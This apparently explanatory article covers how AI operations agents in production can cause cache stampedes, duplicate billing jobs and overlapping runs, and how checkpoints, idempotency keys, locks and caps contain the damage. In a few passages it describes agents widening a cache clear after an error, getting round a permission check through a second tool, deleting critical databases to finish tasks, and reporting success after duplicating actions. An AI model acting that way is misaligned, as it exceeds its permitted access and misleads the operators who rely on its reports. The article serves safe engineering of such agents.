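# AI agents that clear caches, start jobs and change configuration: how far the damage can spread and how to undo it

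## What can an AI agent change in a running system?

An operations agent is an AI model with tools for inspecting and changing a running computer system. It does work that administrators have long done by hand or with scripts, such as reading error logs, finding out why a service has slowed down, and then restarting a program, emptying a cache or changing a setting. Engineers call the live system that users depend on "production", to distinguish it from test copies. A mistake in production can do more harm than the same mistake in a test copy because it can affect users directly, for example by stopping customers from paying.

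The damage from an agent's action depends on what the action affects and whether anyone can undo it. A small online shop has enough parts to show both.

### One request through a small shop

The shop sells kitchen goods. When a customer taps on a kettle, the browser sends a request to the web server, the program that assembles the shop's pages. The web server needs the kettle's description and price, which are in the database, along with the shop's other permanent records of products, customers and orders.

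Database queries are fairly slow, and hundreds of people may look at the same kettle in an hour. So the web server first checks the cache, a fast store of copies of earlier query results. If the cache has the kettle's details, the server sends the page without querying the database. If it doesn't, the server queries the database, sends the page, and saves a copy of the details in the cache for the next visitor.

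Two more parts are outside this path. The configuration store holds settings that change how the software behaves without changing its code, such as whether gift cards are on sale, or how old a cached copy can be before the web server ignores it (600 seconds, say). The job scheduler starts jobs, which are programs that do a batch of work on a schedule or on command. One job runs at 2 a.m. every day to charge customers' saved cards for the day's orders and email the invoices. Another deletes shopping baskets that nobody has touched for a month.

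An agent's tools can reach into every one of these parts, some to look and some to change:

| Part of the shop | What an agent might read | What an agent might change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web server | Error logs, memory use | Restart it, or run a second copy |
| Cache | Share of requests that find a copy | Clear one entry, or all of them |
| Database | Slow queries, size of tables | Edit or delete records |
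| Job scheduler | Which jobs ran, and whether they finished | Start or stop a job |
| Configuration store | Current settings | Replace a setting |

### Clearing, starting, changing

Clearing a cache, starting a job and changing a setting behave quite differently once something has gone wrong, though these three entries in the right-hand column look equally routine.

Clearing a cache deletes copies of data. An engineer at an online shop might do it because a kettle's price has dropped from 40 to 35 but the page still shows 40. The originals are safe in the database, so the shop loses no records. But the deletion can't be undone, because nobody keeps a backup of the cache. The cache refills only as visitors request pages, and until it does, the database has to handle requests that the cache would have answered.

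Starting a job is also a one-off command, and what it changes depends entirely on the program it starts. The basket job deletes rows from the database, while the invoice job takes money. Stopping a job halfway prevents the rest of its work, but if it has already emailed 200 invoices, the customers still have them.

A configuration change replaces one value with another. If the agent lowers the cache's age limit from 600 seconds to 60 so that price changes show up sooner, software can record the old value beforehand and restore it later. That makes configuration changes the most reversible of the three, but restoring the setting doesn't undo what the shop did while the wrong value was in force.

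An action's blast radius is the set of services, data and users that it can harm if it goes wrong. Clearing the kettle's entry in the cache has a tiny blast radius because the next visitor only waits slightly longer. The blast radius is much larger if the agent clears the whole cache, because every page then needs the database, which the checkout also needs.

A checkpoint is a record of a system's state, taken before a change so that somebody can restore that state later. In the shop, it may be just a line in a file recording that the age limit was 600 on Tuesday at 14:05. Rollback means returning the system to an earlier recorded state. Here, that means writing 600 back into the configuration store.

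Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse. If the invoice job runs twice and charges 300 customers a second time, the shop has to send 300 refunds. Restoring last night's copy of the database would erase the shop's record of the second charge, but not the records at the customers' banks. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) puts sent email, posted messages and moved money in this class, and describes the correcting transaction as "code you write before you need it".

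### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps, a person carries them out one by one, and the model guesses at missing facts because it cannot see what is happening. With tools, the model no longer needs a person to carry out the steps. A tool is a function that ordinary software makes available to the model, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts.

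The common interface for such tools is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its latest version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, sets out a fixed sequence. In the shop, with the stale kettle price as the task, it would run like this:

1. The client, which is the application that runs the model, requests a list of tools from the shop's MCP server, a program that stands in front of the cache, the scheduler and the rest. One item on the list is `clear_cache`, which takes a single input called `scope`.
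2. The model receives the list along with the task, and outputs a structured request: call `clear_cache` with the scope "kettle".
3. The client sends the request to the server. The server checks that the input is valid and that the caller has permission, then runs the real command.
4. The result ("1 entry removed") travels back through the client to the model as text.
5. The model produces its next step from that result. It might load the kettle page to check the price, or clear something else, or stop.

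The model's request is carried out by software, which accesses the cache with a credential. This is a key or account that lets the system identify the caller and look up what the caller may do. The credential matters more than anything in the model's instructions because it limits what a bad call can do. If the shop's credential covers the entire cache, one wrong word in the `scope` field could clear every page in the shop instead of the page for a single kettle.

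Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud shows how wide that limit can be. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent can run practically any command that a person could type into Azure's command-line tool, within the permissions the customer has given the agent's own account. The "Contributor" role on a group of resources, for example, lets the agent manage everything in the group. Microsoft blocks a few kinds of command whatever the permissions, including delete commands and any command on the vault where Azure keeps passwords and keys.

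MCP leaves much to whoever builds the client. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person naming them. Servers must check inputs, control access and limit how often a caller can invoke a tool, and they may show a caller only the tools its credential permits. A person who can refuse a call "SHOULD" always be present, but in technical standards the capitalized word marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how to ask that person.

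Servers can also label their tools to show whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it deals with the outside world, and whether it is idempotent, which means that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. `clear_cache` would be destructive but idempotent, because clearing the shop's cache a second time still leaves it empty. A tool that starts the invoice job would not be idempotent, because a second run would invoice the 300 customers again. If a label is missing, a client should assume that the tool makes changes, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat. On its blog, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that every label is only a hint, and that many servers ship without any, clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

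### Who uses operations agents

The large cloud companies now sell these agents or run their own. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, put its DevOps Agent on general sale on 31 March 2026 and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent (AWS, 2026). The product page carries testimonials from customers including United Airlines, T-Mobile and Capital One. Testimonials on a sales page are weak evidence of how well a product works, but they suggest what customers use it for, and most of these describe finding the cause of a fault. Western Governors University, a large online university, reports resolving one disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, after the agent traced the fault to the configuration of a single function. T-Mobile says it is still piloting the product.

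AWS later gave the agent the ability to make changes, but more cautiously. An entry dated 25 August 2026 in AWS's *What's new* introduces "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available from the start, but actions that create or modify resources stay off until the customer turns them on. A separate set of permissions, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), covers changes that a human operator has approved. For investigations, AWS's guidance on restricting the agent's access advises customers to grant only read-only permissions.

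Microsoft goes further with Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large live services running. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure and a person approves or denies it, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review, but Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan and each scheduled task, though it recommends Review for production incidents. Microsoft also connects the agent to Amazon's cloud through an MCP server that AWS runs. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that an in-house agent at Google has handled thousands of incidents and acts without approval only on minor ones.

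None of this shows how many production changes agents now make. The nearest figure comes from Vercel, a web hosting company. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in June 2026 that coding agents trigger more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months before. According to paddo, who relays the number, it includes previews, which agents generate in bulk. It also covers agents that write software, not agents that look after running systems.

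### What differs from a script

Administrators have automated their work for decades, and a badly written script can empty a cache as thoroughly as any AI. But an agent chooses its actions as it runs, whereas a person chooses a script's actions when writing it.

A script runs the commands its author wrote, whatever the circumstances. Microsoft advertises that its agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. Microsoft's example begins with an alert about high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, sees no recent software release that might explain it, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar problem before. It then proposes a restart, though nobody wrote a rule linking those facts to that action. Once a person approves, the agent restarts the service and confirms that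 memory use has fallen to 42%.

This flexibility is an agent's main attraction, but it also makes an agent harder to test than a script. To correct the stale kettle price, an agent could clear one cache entry, clear the whole cache, lower the age limit in the configuration store, or start a job that reloads the entire catalogue. All four would work, but they differ greatly in how far any damage could spread. An agent that clears one entry the first time may clear the whole cache the next time because the logs looked slightly different.

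An agent can also choose an action and carry it out within a few seconds, so no colleague can review it first unless the software forces a pause. A script runs just as fast, but somebody chose its action in advance and could show it to a colleague before running it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that at an agent's speed and scale, a failure can spread further and faster than one that a human operator causes.

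Scripts and agents also respond differently to errors. A simple script stops or does whatever its author planned for that error. Under MCP, the client should pass a tool's error message back to the model so that the model can adjust its inputs and try again. Most of the time this is useful, since the model may only have misspelt the name of a cache entry. But the next attempt may affect more of the system. If the server rejects the scope "kettle", the model may try "all". If it lacks permission to clear the cache, it may get the same effect through a second tool that the permission check doesn't cover, by setting the age limit to zero in the configuration store. The web server then ignores every copy in the cache until someone changes the setting back.

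Microsoft's agent first tries a command with its own account. If Azure denies access, the agent explains the denial and offers an administrator a button that reruns the command with the administrator's credentials. The administrator makes the decision, but one click can extend the agent's permissions for that command from its own to the administrator's. Other agents have got around restrictions on their own. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions cases in which agents trying to finish a task took critical databases offline or deleted them.

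## Why can clearing a cache overload the system behind it?

A cache lets a small database serve a busy site, but the site then can't run without the cache. Suppose the kitchen shop has grown, and its pages now look up product details 10,000 times a second. The cache has a copy for 95% of these lookups (the hit rate). The other 5% miss, so the database answers 500 queries a second.

Then an agent clears the whole cache to correct the price of one kettle. Every lookup now misses the cache and goes to the database, which receives 10,000 queries a second, twenty times as many as before. Engineers use the term "cache stampede" for a surge of requests to the system behind a cache when many entries vanish at once.

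Say the database can handle 2,000 queries a second, four times its usual load. It reaches that limit when 20% of requests miss the cache, so the agent can overload it without clearing everything. If the agent clears the entries behind a fifth of the hits, the hit rate drops from 95% to 76% and the database gets 2,400 queries a second.

The shop could buy a database that copes with all 10,000, but avoiding that expense is a major reason it has a cache. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the same database can support a service that handles 3,000 a second. Operators knowingly run their systems this way because it is much more efficient.

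Clearing even a single entry can cause a small stampede. If the kettle is on the front page, its entry may be looked up 2,000 times a second. If the database query takes a tenth of a second, 200 lookups arrive before the first result is cached, and each can send the same query to the database.

### How the overload sustains itself

A short surge might not matter much, since the cache would refill and the load would drop back to 500. What can prevent this is the timeout, the longest that a web server waits for an answer before it treats the query as failed. With a timeout of one second, the shop's trouble develops like this:

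1. The database receives 10,000 queries a second and answers 2,000, so its backlog grows by 8,000 every second.
2. Within a quarter of a second, the backlog reaches 2,000 queries, a full second of work. Any query that arrives now will time out before the database gets to it.
3. When a query times out, the web server has no answer to copy into the cache. The entry stays empty, and the next lookup for that product misses too.
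4. Web servers try again, and so do customers who reload the page. If each failed query leads to two retries, up to 30,000 queries a second reach the database.
5. Unless someone has programmed the database to drop queries that have timed out, it keeps working through them and spends its capacity on answers that nobody will use.

The database still answers the earliest queries in time, and popular products return to the cache first. The shop recovers if this raises the hit rate far enough, but retries make that harder. Before the clear, a hit rate of 80% was enough to keep the database within its capacity. Now that each miss can produce three queries, the hit rate must reach about 93%.

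*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for this pattern, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Under the paper's framework, a system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload. It is vulnerable if it copes with its normal load but a temporary overload can cause lasting failure. The shop was already vulnerable before the agent acted, even though every page loaded quickly.

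Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and, including one case from inside Twitter, identified 22 at 11 organisations. Many reports gave little detail, so the classification depends partly on the researchers' judgement. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. By their count, at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable.

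Huang and colleagues also reproduced the cache version. Their test site had a database of 34.6 million entries, a one-gigabyte cache and a one-second timeout. They deleted the most popular items from the cache, then ran the site for an hour to see if it recovered. At low request rates it recovered even when they wiped the entire cache, but as the rate rose, smaller and smaller deletions were enough to prevent recovery. A two-second timeout made the site more robust, but failed requests took longer to detect. They concede that such a cache would probably recover eventually, but they count an hour without recovery as a failure because no company can wait that long.

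The model also gives a safe load, below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone. This is the normal capacity divided by both the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load and the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. With a 95% hit rate, the shop's database can support 40,000 lookups a second. An empty cache cuts that by a factor of 20, and two retries per failure triple the load, so the safe load is 40,000 / 60, or about 667 lookups a second. If there is no limit on retries, there is no safe load.

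When the load is between the safe load and the normal capacity, small differences can determine whether the system recovers. Huang and colleagues ran another experiment on a database whose clients retried failed requests. They cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds, and successful requests fell by about 90% and never recovered. When the cut lasted nine seconds, the database recovered. So an agent can't assume that clearing a cache is safe just because the same clear worked last week.

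### Facebook in 2010, GitHub in 2026

On 23 September 2010, Facebook was down or unreachable for many of its users for about two and a half hours, its worst outage in over four years. No AI was involved. Facebook (2010) blamed an automated system meant to repair bad configuration values. When a client (a program that used these values) found an invalid copy in the cache, it fetched a fresh one from the permanent store. This worked well when only the cached copy was bad.

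That day, Facebook's staff changed the permanent copy of one value, and the software interpreted the new value as invalid. Every client detected the error and queried the same cluster of databases to fix it, and the cluster was soon receiving hundreds of thousands of queries a second.

The databases began to return errors. Each client treated an error as another invalid value and deleted the corresponding entry from the cache, which led to more queries. The queries continued even after engineers fixed the original problem, because each failed query produced new ones. To break the loop, Facebook had to stop all traffic to the database cluster, which meant turning off the site. Once the databases had recovered, Facebook let people back in slowly and left the automatic correction switched off.

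An operations agent could recreate this loop even if its software had no such rule. If it took the errors that followed a cache clear as a sign of more bad entries, it might clear those too.

Some stampedes end once the trigger is removed, without becoming metastable. GitHub (2026) reports that on 3 March 2026 a bug in a deployment made every user's cached settings expire, and the system then recalculated and rewrote them all. At the peak, about 40% of requests to github.com failed, but the service recovered after engineers rolled back the deployment. GitHub's account mentions no AI agent.

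A month earlier, the same cache had contributed to an overload although nobody had cleared it. On a Saturday, GitHub had shortened the cache's refresh time from 12 hours to 2. Traffic was light, and a health check right after the change would have found nothing wrong. On Monday, the extra writes from more frequent refreshes coincided with peak traffic, another product release, and two popular apps that had begun to send more than ten times as many read requests. Together they overwhelmed the database that handles logins.

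### Breaking the loop

Operators usually end a metastable failure by shedding load, which means refusing some of the traffic. Huang and colleagues found this in more than half of their cases, but note that it is hard to know how much to refuse. At Twitter, operators cut the load on one service to more than 20% below an earlier, healthy level, and its success rate still fell. The service recovered only after a restart.

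Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload, the usual focus, is a symptom, and that the cause is a loop of components that each react sensibly to trouble but in doing so make it worse for one another. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. After a long enough surge, retries kept the backlog growing without limit. They prefer to have the server handle new requests before retries, which can remove the failure without rejecting any requests.

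The computers that run AI agents can fail in much the same way. They keep a prefix cache, which stores a model's processing of earlier text so that the model doesn't have to repeat it at every step. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026), temporary surges left this cache stuck in a cycle of discarding and recomputing. This happened at 46% to 70% of the load that would overwhelm the system without a surge. *Inside the Trap* (2026) reports the same collapse in separate experiments. According to *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), suspending work ends the cycle far more reliably than refusing new work does.

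### How agents handled a metastable failure

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether an operations agent would recognise such a loop. It is a benchmark of 90 faults in a live test system, and the agents diagnosed and repaired between 27% and 61% of them. One fault, a metastable failure in a hotel booking application, involves the same feedback from retries but no cache clear.

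The benchmark's software sets a 50-millisecond timeout on calls between the application's parts and allows 30 retries. It then sends 3,000 requests a second, which the application can just about handle, and briefly overloads the processors. Calls time out and are retried at the same time, and the retries keep the application overloaded after the processors are free again.

Each metastable problem in SREGym combines a bad application setting with a limit on processing power or memory. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the application's deployment. The agents reliably found the bad setting, but none identified both causes. In one run, OpenAI's Codex found the limit but then dismissed the setting as a side effect. In another, an agent blamed a network rule that didn't exist, so it never restarted the programs, and the loop continued.

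Some agents restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the accumulated retries. But restarting programs is a risky habit, because it also clears any cached copies they keep in their own memory. Clark and colleagues tested models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

### Safer ways to clear a cache

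The simplest protection is to clear only the outdated entries. The agent then has to know every entry that contains the old price, including search results and the front page, and any it misses will stay wrong.

A shop with servers on two continents could clear its cache one region at a time, but customers in the two regions would see different prices for a while. If both regions share a database, clearing one of two equal regions would still overload it, because the database would receive 5,250 queries a second and its limit is 2,000.

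The agent can also clear the cache gradually. If it clears a tenth of the cache, chosen at random, the database gets about 1,450 queries a second, which it can handle. The agent then waits for those entries to refill before it clears more. This can be slow. *Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) reports that a cache server at Facebook needed a few hours to reach 90% of its peak hit rate, so upgrading a group of them could take over 12 hours. Facebook later changed the software so that cached data survived an upgrade.

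A web server can merge identical requests to prevent a stampede on a single entry. It sends one query for the kettle and gives the answer to all 200 waiting lookups. If that query is slow or fails, all 200 lookups are delayed or fail too. Each web server merges only its own requests, so 50 servers may still send 50 queries.

Facebook's leases extend the idea to all servers. When a lookup misses, the cache issues a token, called a lease, that lets one web server fetch the data and store it. By default, the cache issues one token per entry every ten seconds. Other servers requesting that entry wait briefly and try again, and by then it is usually there. For a set of entries especially prone to stampedes, Nishtala and colleagues found that leases cut the peak from 17,000 database queries a second to 1,300. Leases delay some requests slightly, and they help less after a full clear because the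 misses are spread over many different entries.

The cache can also keep serving the old copy while one web server fetches the new one. Facebook kept deleted values for a short time for this purpose and found that most of its applications could use them without being modified. A shop that did this would show an outdated price a little longer, which it might accept on a product page but not at the checkout.

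Finally, operators can warm a cache by filling it before it takes full traffic. Facebook filled empty caches from full ones elsewhere, which brought a group of servers back to full capacity in hours instead of days. This method requires a second, full cache and can copy outdated entries. If a price changed during copying, the new cache could store the old price and keep it indefinitely. Facebook reduced this risk by blocking copies of an entry for two seconds after each deletion, and accepted the few errors that remained.

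### When the cache should have been cleared

An agent that never clears a cache is no safer, because the cache can keep serving outdated data. If a kettle's price has risen from 35 to 40 but the cache still holds the old price, the shop loses money on every sale made at 35. A cached permission may let a dismissed employee keep reading customer records.

Such errors can last if the software that normally removes old entries fails. At Facebook, each database change triggered deletions in the caches. In an earlier design, a configuration error could send these deletions to the wrong servers, and engineers often had to restart all the cache servers, a few at a time, to clear the old data. Facebook later recorded the deletions in the database's log so that software could repeat any that were lost.

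Clearing an entry too early can also fail. Large sites keep several copies of their database, and a change takes time to reach them all. If the agent clears the kettle's entry before the new price has arrived, the cache may refill from an outdated copy and show the old price again. The agent might then conclude that clearing one entry wasn't enough and clear the whole cache.

### Refilling instead of undoing

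Even if the cache had a backup, restoring it wouldn't be a useful way to undo a clear, because it would bring back the wrong price the agent was trying to remove, along with outdated copies of every other value that had changed since. The cache has to be refilled instead, and if the database is already overloaded, someone has to reduce the traffic until enough entries are back. *When is the Cache Warm?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) uses records from production systems to derive rules of thumb for how long refilling takes.

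Some caches also contain things that are slow to rebuild or are not copies at all. Facebook's engineers stored the results of long machine-learning calculations in theirs, along with markers showing that the local database copy might be out of date. Deleting an ordinary entry adds load but leaves the data correct, whereas deleting one of these markers could cause a web server to use old data. An agent should find out what a cache contains before clearing it.

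It also needs the current lookup rate, the hit rate, the database's capacity and the retry limit. With these it can estimate how many queries a particular clear would cause, and whether clearing less of the cache or waiting for a quieter hour would keep the load within capacity. In the middle of the night, at 600 lookups a second, the shop could recover from a full clear. For systems too complicated for this calculation, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models, simulations and test services to predict when a service is vulnerable.

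Before clearing the cache, the agent should confirm that the corrected data has reached every copy of the database and that someone can shed load quickly if the estimate is wrong. GitHub found during its February overload that its switches for blocking traffic were too coarse. After the clear, the agent should watch the hit rate and the database's load, and it shouldn't clear anything else if errors rise.

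## What can go wrong when an agent starts a job?

When an agent clears a cache, the database can refill it, because the cache held only copies. A job often changes the original data or affects things outside the shop, such as customers' bank accounts and inboxes, and the shop can't undo those changes just by waiting.

### Charging 40,000 customers twice

The shop now sends 40,000 invoices a night. One night the 2 a.m. run fails to start, and in the morning an operations agent starts it manually. The job charges 100 customers a second, so it needs 400 seconds, but the agent's tool call times out after 30 seconds. The agent checks the list of completed runs, finds none for that day, and starts the job again one minute after its first call.

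The first run was working normally but hadn't finished. The job marks orders as invoiced only at the end of the batch, so the second run picks up the same 40,000 orders. By the time the first run ends, the second has charged 34,000 customers again, and it charges the other 6,000 in the next minute. At an average of 50 per order, the shop has taken 2 million that it isn't owed.

The timeout could have meant that the request never arrived, that the job was still running, or that it had finished and the network had lost the reply. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat will do nothing new. An empty list of completed runs provides neither, because the job could still be running.

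In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action, using simulated services for billing, email, deployments and other work. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, six leading models checked before retrying, so they repeated it in only 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Across the whole study, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an action.

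More careful checking can't reliably prevent duplicates. Li's proof compares a request that never ran with one that is merely slow, when the agent can't tell them apart. If the request never ran, the agent must eventually repeat it to finish the task. If a slow request takes longer than that, the agent will repeat it too. Waiting works if there is a known limit on how long a request can take. But when Li let the delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still allowed duplicates in 16% of episodes.

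### How a key prevents the second batch

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. With one, the shop's morning goes differently:

1. The agent asks the scheduler to start the invoice job with the key `invoices-4-december`.
2. The scheduler looks for the key in its records, doesn't find it, stores it and starts the job. The lookup and the storing must be a single indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both find the key missing.
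3. The call times out, and the agent sends the same request with the same key.
4. The scheduler finds the key and starts nothing. It replies that the first run is still going and has charged 6,000 of 40,000 customers.

If the first request had never arrived, the scheduler would have had no record of the key, and the retry would have started the job. So the agent can repeat the request without knowing what happened to the first one. This also protects the shop when someone restores an agent from a checkpoint and the agent repeats a call.

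If the job crashes after 12,000 invoices, the scheduler must be able to resume the batch. Each charge also needs its own key, such as the order number, and not just one key for the whole batch. The job passes each charge's key to the payment company. In Li's test environment, billing follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so repeating a key returns the original charge if the details are the same and an error if they differ.

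A poorly chosen key can still let the same job run twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its inputs and a time window. For the invoice job, two agents would compute different keys for the same batch, and a single agent would get a new key if it recalculated after the time window had passed. A key based on the billing date avoids both problems. Services also delete keys eventually, so if the scheduler keeps them for 24 hours, a retry two days later starts a new run.

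Agents do use keys when a service accepts them. When Li changed the services so that every action that needed a key could take one, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the end.

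A model can be shown the correct key and still not use it. Liu and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key alongside a useless one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the useless one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models from the same family chose correctly every time.

### Skipping a run or risking a second one

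Sometimes there is no key, and somebody has to decide whether it would be worse to skip a run or to run the job twice. Google's own job scheduler is generally designed to skip the run, according to Davidovič in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering. The job's owner can usually start a missed run later, but can't recall a newsletter that has already gone out.

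Whether it is safer to risk missing a run or running twice depends on the job. A clean-up job that runs every five minutes can safely do either. Payroll is harder, because the company must neither skip it nor run it twice. Davidovič therefore advises owners to monitor their jobs, so that a person notices a missed run and decides what to do. In the shop, an agent that can't tell whether the invoices went out should leave the job alone and alert someone, because charging customers a few hours late does far less harm than having to issue 40,000 refunds.

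Google's scheduler is also designed to make the choice unnecessary. It runs as several copies, and only one, the leader, may start jobs. The leader records each launch with a majority of the copies before the launch begins and again when it ends. If the leader crashes in between, the new leader looks up the job by a name fixed in advance and launches it only if it isn't there. The name includes the scheduled time because otherwise the new leader might mistake a finished job for an earlier run and launch it again.

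A scheduler can also run a job twice without an agent's involvement. Google Cloud promises that its scheduling service will run each job "at least once", and warns that in rare cases it may run a job more than once. The job therefore has to be safe to repeat even if no agent ever starts it.

### Two processes and an empty record

Two runs can also do damage together when each would be harmless alone. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage caused this way at Amazon's cloud business on the night of 19 to 20 October 2025. Ordinary automation caused it, with no AI agent involved.

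DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing which addresses belonged under each name. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the system would keep working if one failed.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. That night, one Enactor passed this check but was then unusually slow. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere, then started a clean-up that deletes very old plans. At about the same time, the slow Enactor reached the main DynamoDB endpoint for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up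 deleted that old plan, although it was now in use, which removed every IP address for the endpoint.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the record by hand. This took from 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. Each update to a name was a single transaction, which kept two Enactors from mixing their changes to that name but didn't stop an old plan from replacing a newer one.

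An agent could cause the same kind of overlap in the shop. It might start a job that loads a supplier's prices, decide the job has stalled, and start it again with a newer price list. If the second run finishes first, the first run then overwrites the new prices with the old ones.

The usual protection is a lock, a shared record that only one run can hold at a time. It needs an expiry time, because otherwise a run that crashed while holding it would block the job for good. But if the lock lasts ten minutes and a slow run takes twelve, another run can start while the first is still writing. A healthy run should therefore renew its lock regularly and stop as soon as it can't. Similarly, in Google's scheduler, a leader that loses its position must immediately stop launching jobs.

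A frozen run can't detect that its lock has expired, so the database needs its own check. Each new holder of the lock gets a higher number and sends it with every write, and the database rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. A comparable check at each write would have kept the old plan out of the DynamoDB record. node-cron's *Distributed Coordination*, the documentation for a scheduler that offers such locks, warns that a crash or badly mismatched clocks can still cause a second run, and tells users to make their jobs safe to repeat.

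### An empty list that meant everything

A job can also run exactly once, without interference, and still act on the wrong things. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter in the same book, gives Google's best-known example, which the programming podcast Coding Blocks summarises in its notes. Automation erased the disks of machines that Google was retiring. When it ran a second time, it correctly found no machines left to erase, but the software treated the empty list as an instruction to erase everything. It erased almost all the machines in Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of data close to users.

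*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018), by two Google engineers, describes the cause more briefly as a query bug that occurred when an engineer tried to send a single rack of machines for erasure. Users got slower responses, and the clean-up took two days of manual work. AI was not involved in this case either.

Wrong assumptions about data, like empty lists, can make a job select too many machines. Perot and Schulman also recall a script for retiring old network switches that began to match every machine that distributed incoming traffic, because the data it relied on had changed. Those machines kept working only because they had received no notice that they were retired. In another case that Google recounts, automation assumed that a machine held no data if its first disk was unused. Engineers had deliberately left that disk unused on a large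 storage cluster, so the automation wiped the whole cluster. Google had other copies of the data.

An operations agent could easily end up with an empty list of targets. Suppose it looks up test customers to delete their shopping baskets, but the lookup fails and returns nothing. If the agent passes the empty list to the deletion job, and the job treats an empty list as "all customers", it will delete every basket in the shop.

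The job should refuse an empty list, and refuse a request with no limits unless the caller explicitly asks for everything. It should also have a preview that counts what it would affect without changing anything. An agent that expected 12 baskets and sees 85,000 has a clear reason to stop. The preview should save the exact list, and the real run should act only on that list, since the selection could otherwise change between the two. The job should still check that each basket is abandoned before deleting it, because the customer may have come back since the preview.

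Caps limit the damage if the preview fails or nobody reads it. Google's automation needs approval from a separate service before it acts on a machine. In Perot and Schulman's examples, the service might let automation retire at most 1% of a data centre's traffic-distributing machines per hour, or reboot at most 5% of its content delivery machines at once. The service can also stop approving a type of change if recent ones caused trouble. A cap needs to cover a period of time, because an agent limited to deleting 500 baskets per run could delete all 85,000 by starting the job 170 times.

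A fixed cap suits the invoice job less well, since 40,000 is a normal number for one night. The job could instead compare each night's number with those of recent nights and stop if it is, say, 50% higher. Someone would have to raise the limit on the busiest shopping days. Google's permission service allows such exceptions, which expire automatically.

### Work that a job sets off

Each successful charge in the shop might also trigger a receipt, a loyalty credit and a packing order. One command from the agent then leads to 120,000 further actions, often in systems that the agent can't see. If the invoices run twice, the warehouse may pack every order twice. Each follow-on action therefore needs its own protection against repeats, such as a rule that the warehouse packs each order only once.

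The AWS outage shows how long follow-on work can last. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers couldn't renew its leases on them. These are time-limited records that the system needs to start new virtual machines. When DynamoDB returned, so many leases had expired that the system couldn't renew them before the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. A cache clear can cause the same kind of self-sustaining overload. AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, and the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the DNS repair.

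Then a backlog of network updates left new virtual machines without proper connections. Some of them failed health checks, and automation removed working equipment from service. Meanwhile, AWS's data warehouse service, Redshift, had started replacing machines whose credentials had expired, but it couldn't get new machines. AWS finished restoring the affected Redshift clusters at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after it fixed the original fault.

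### Stopping halfway

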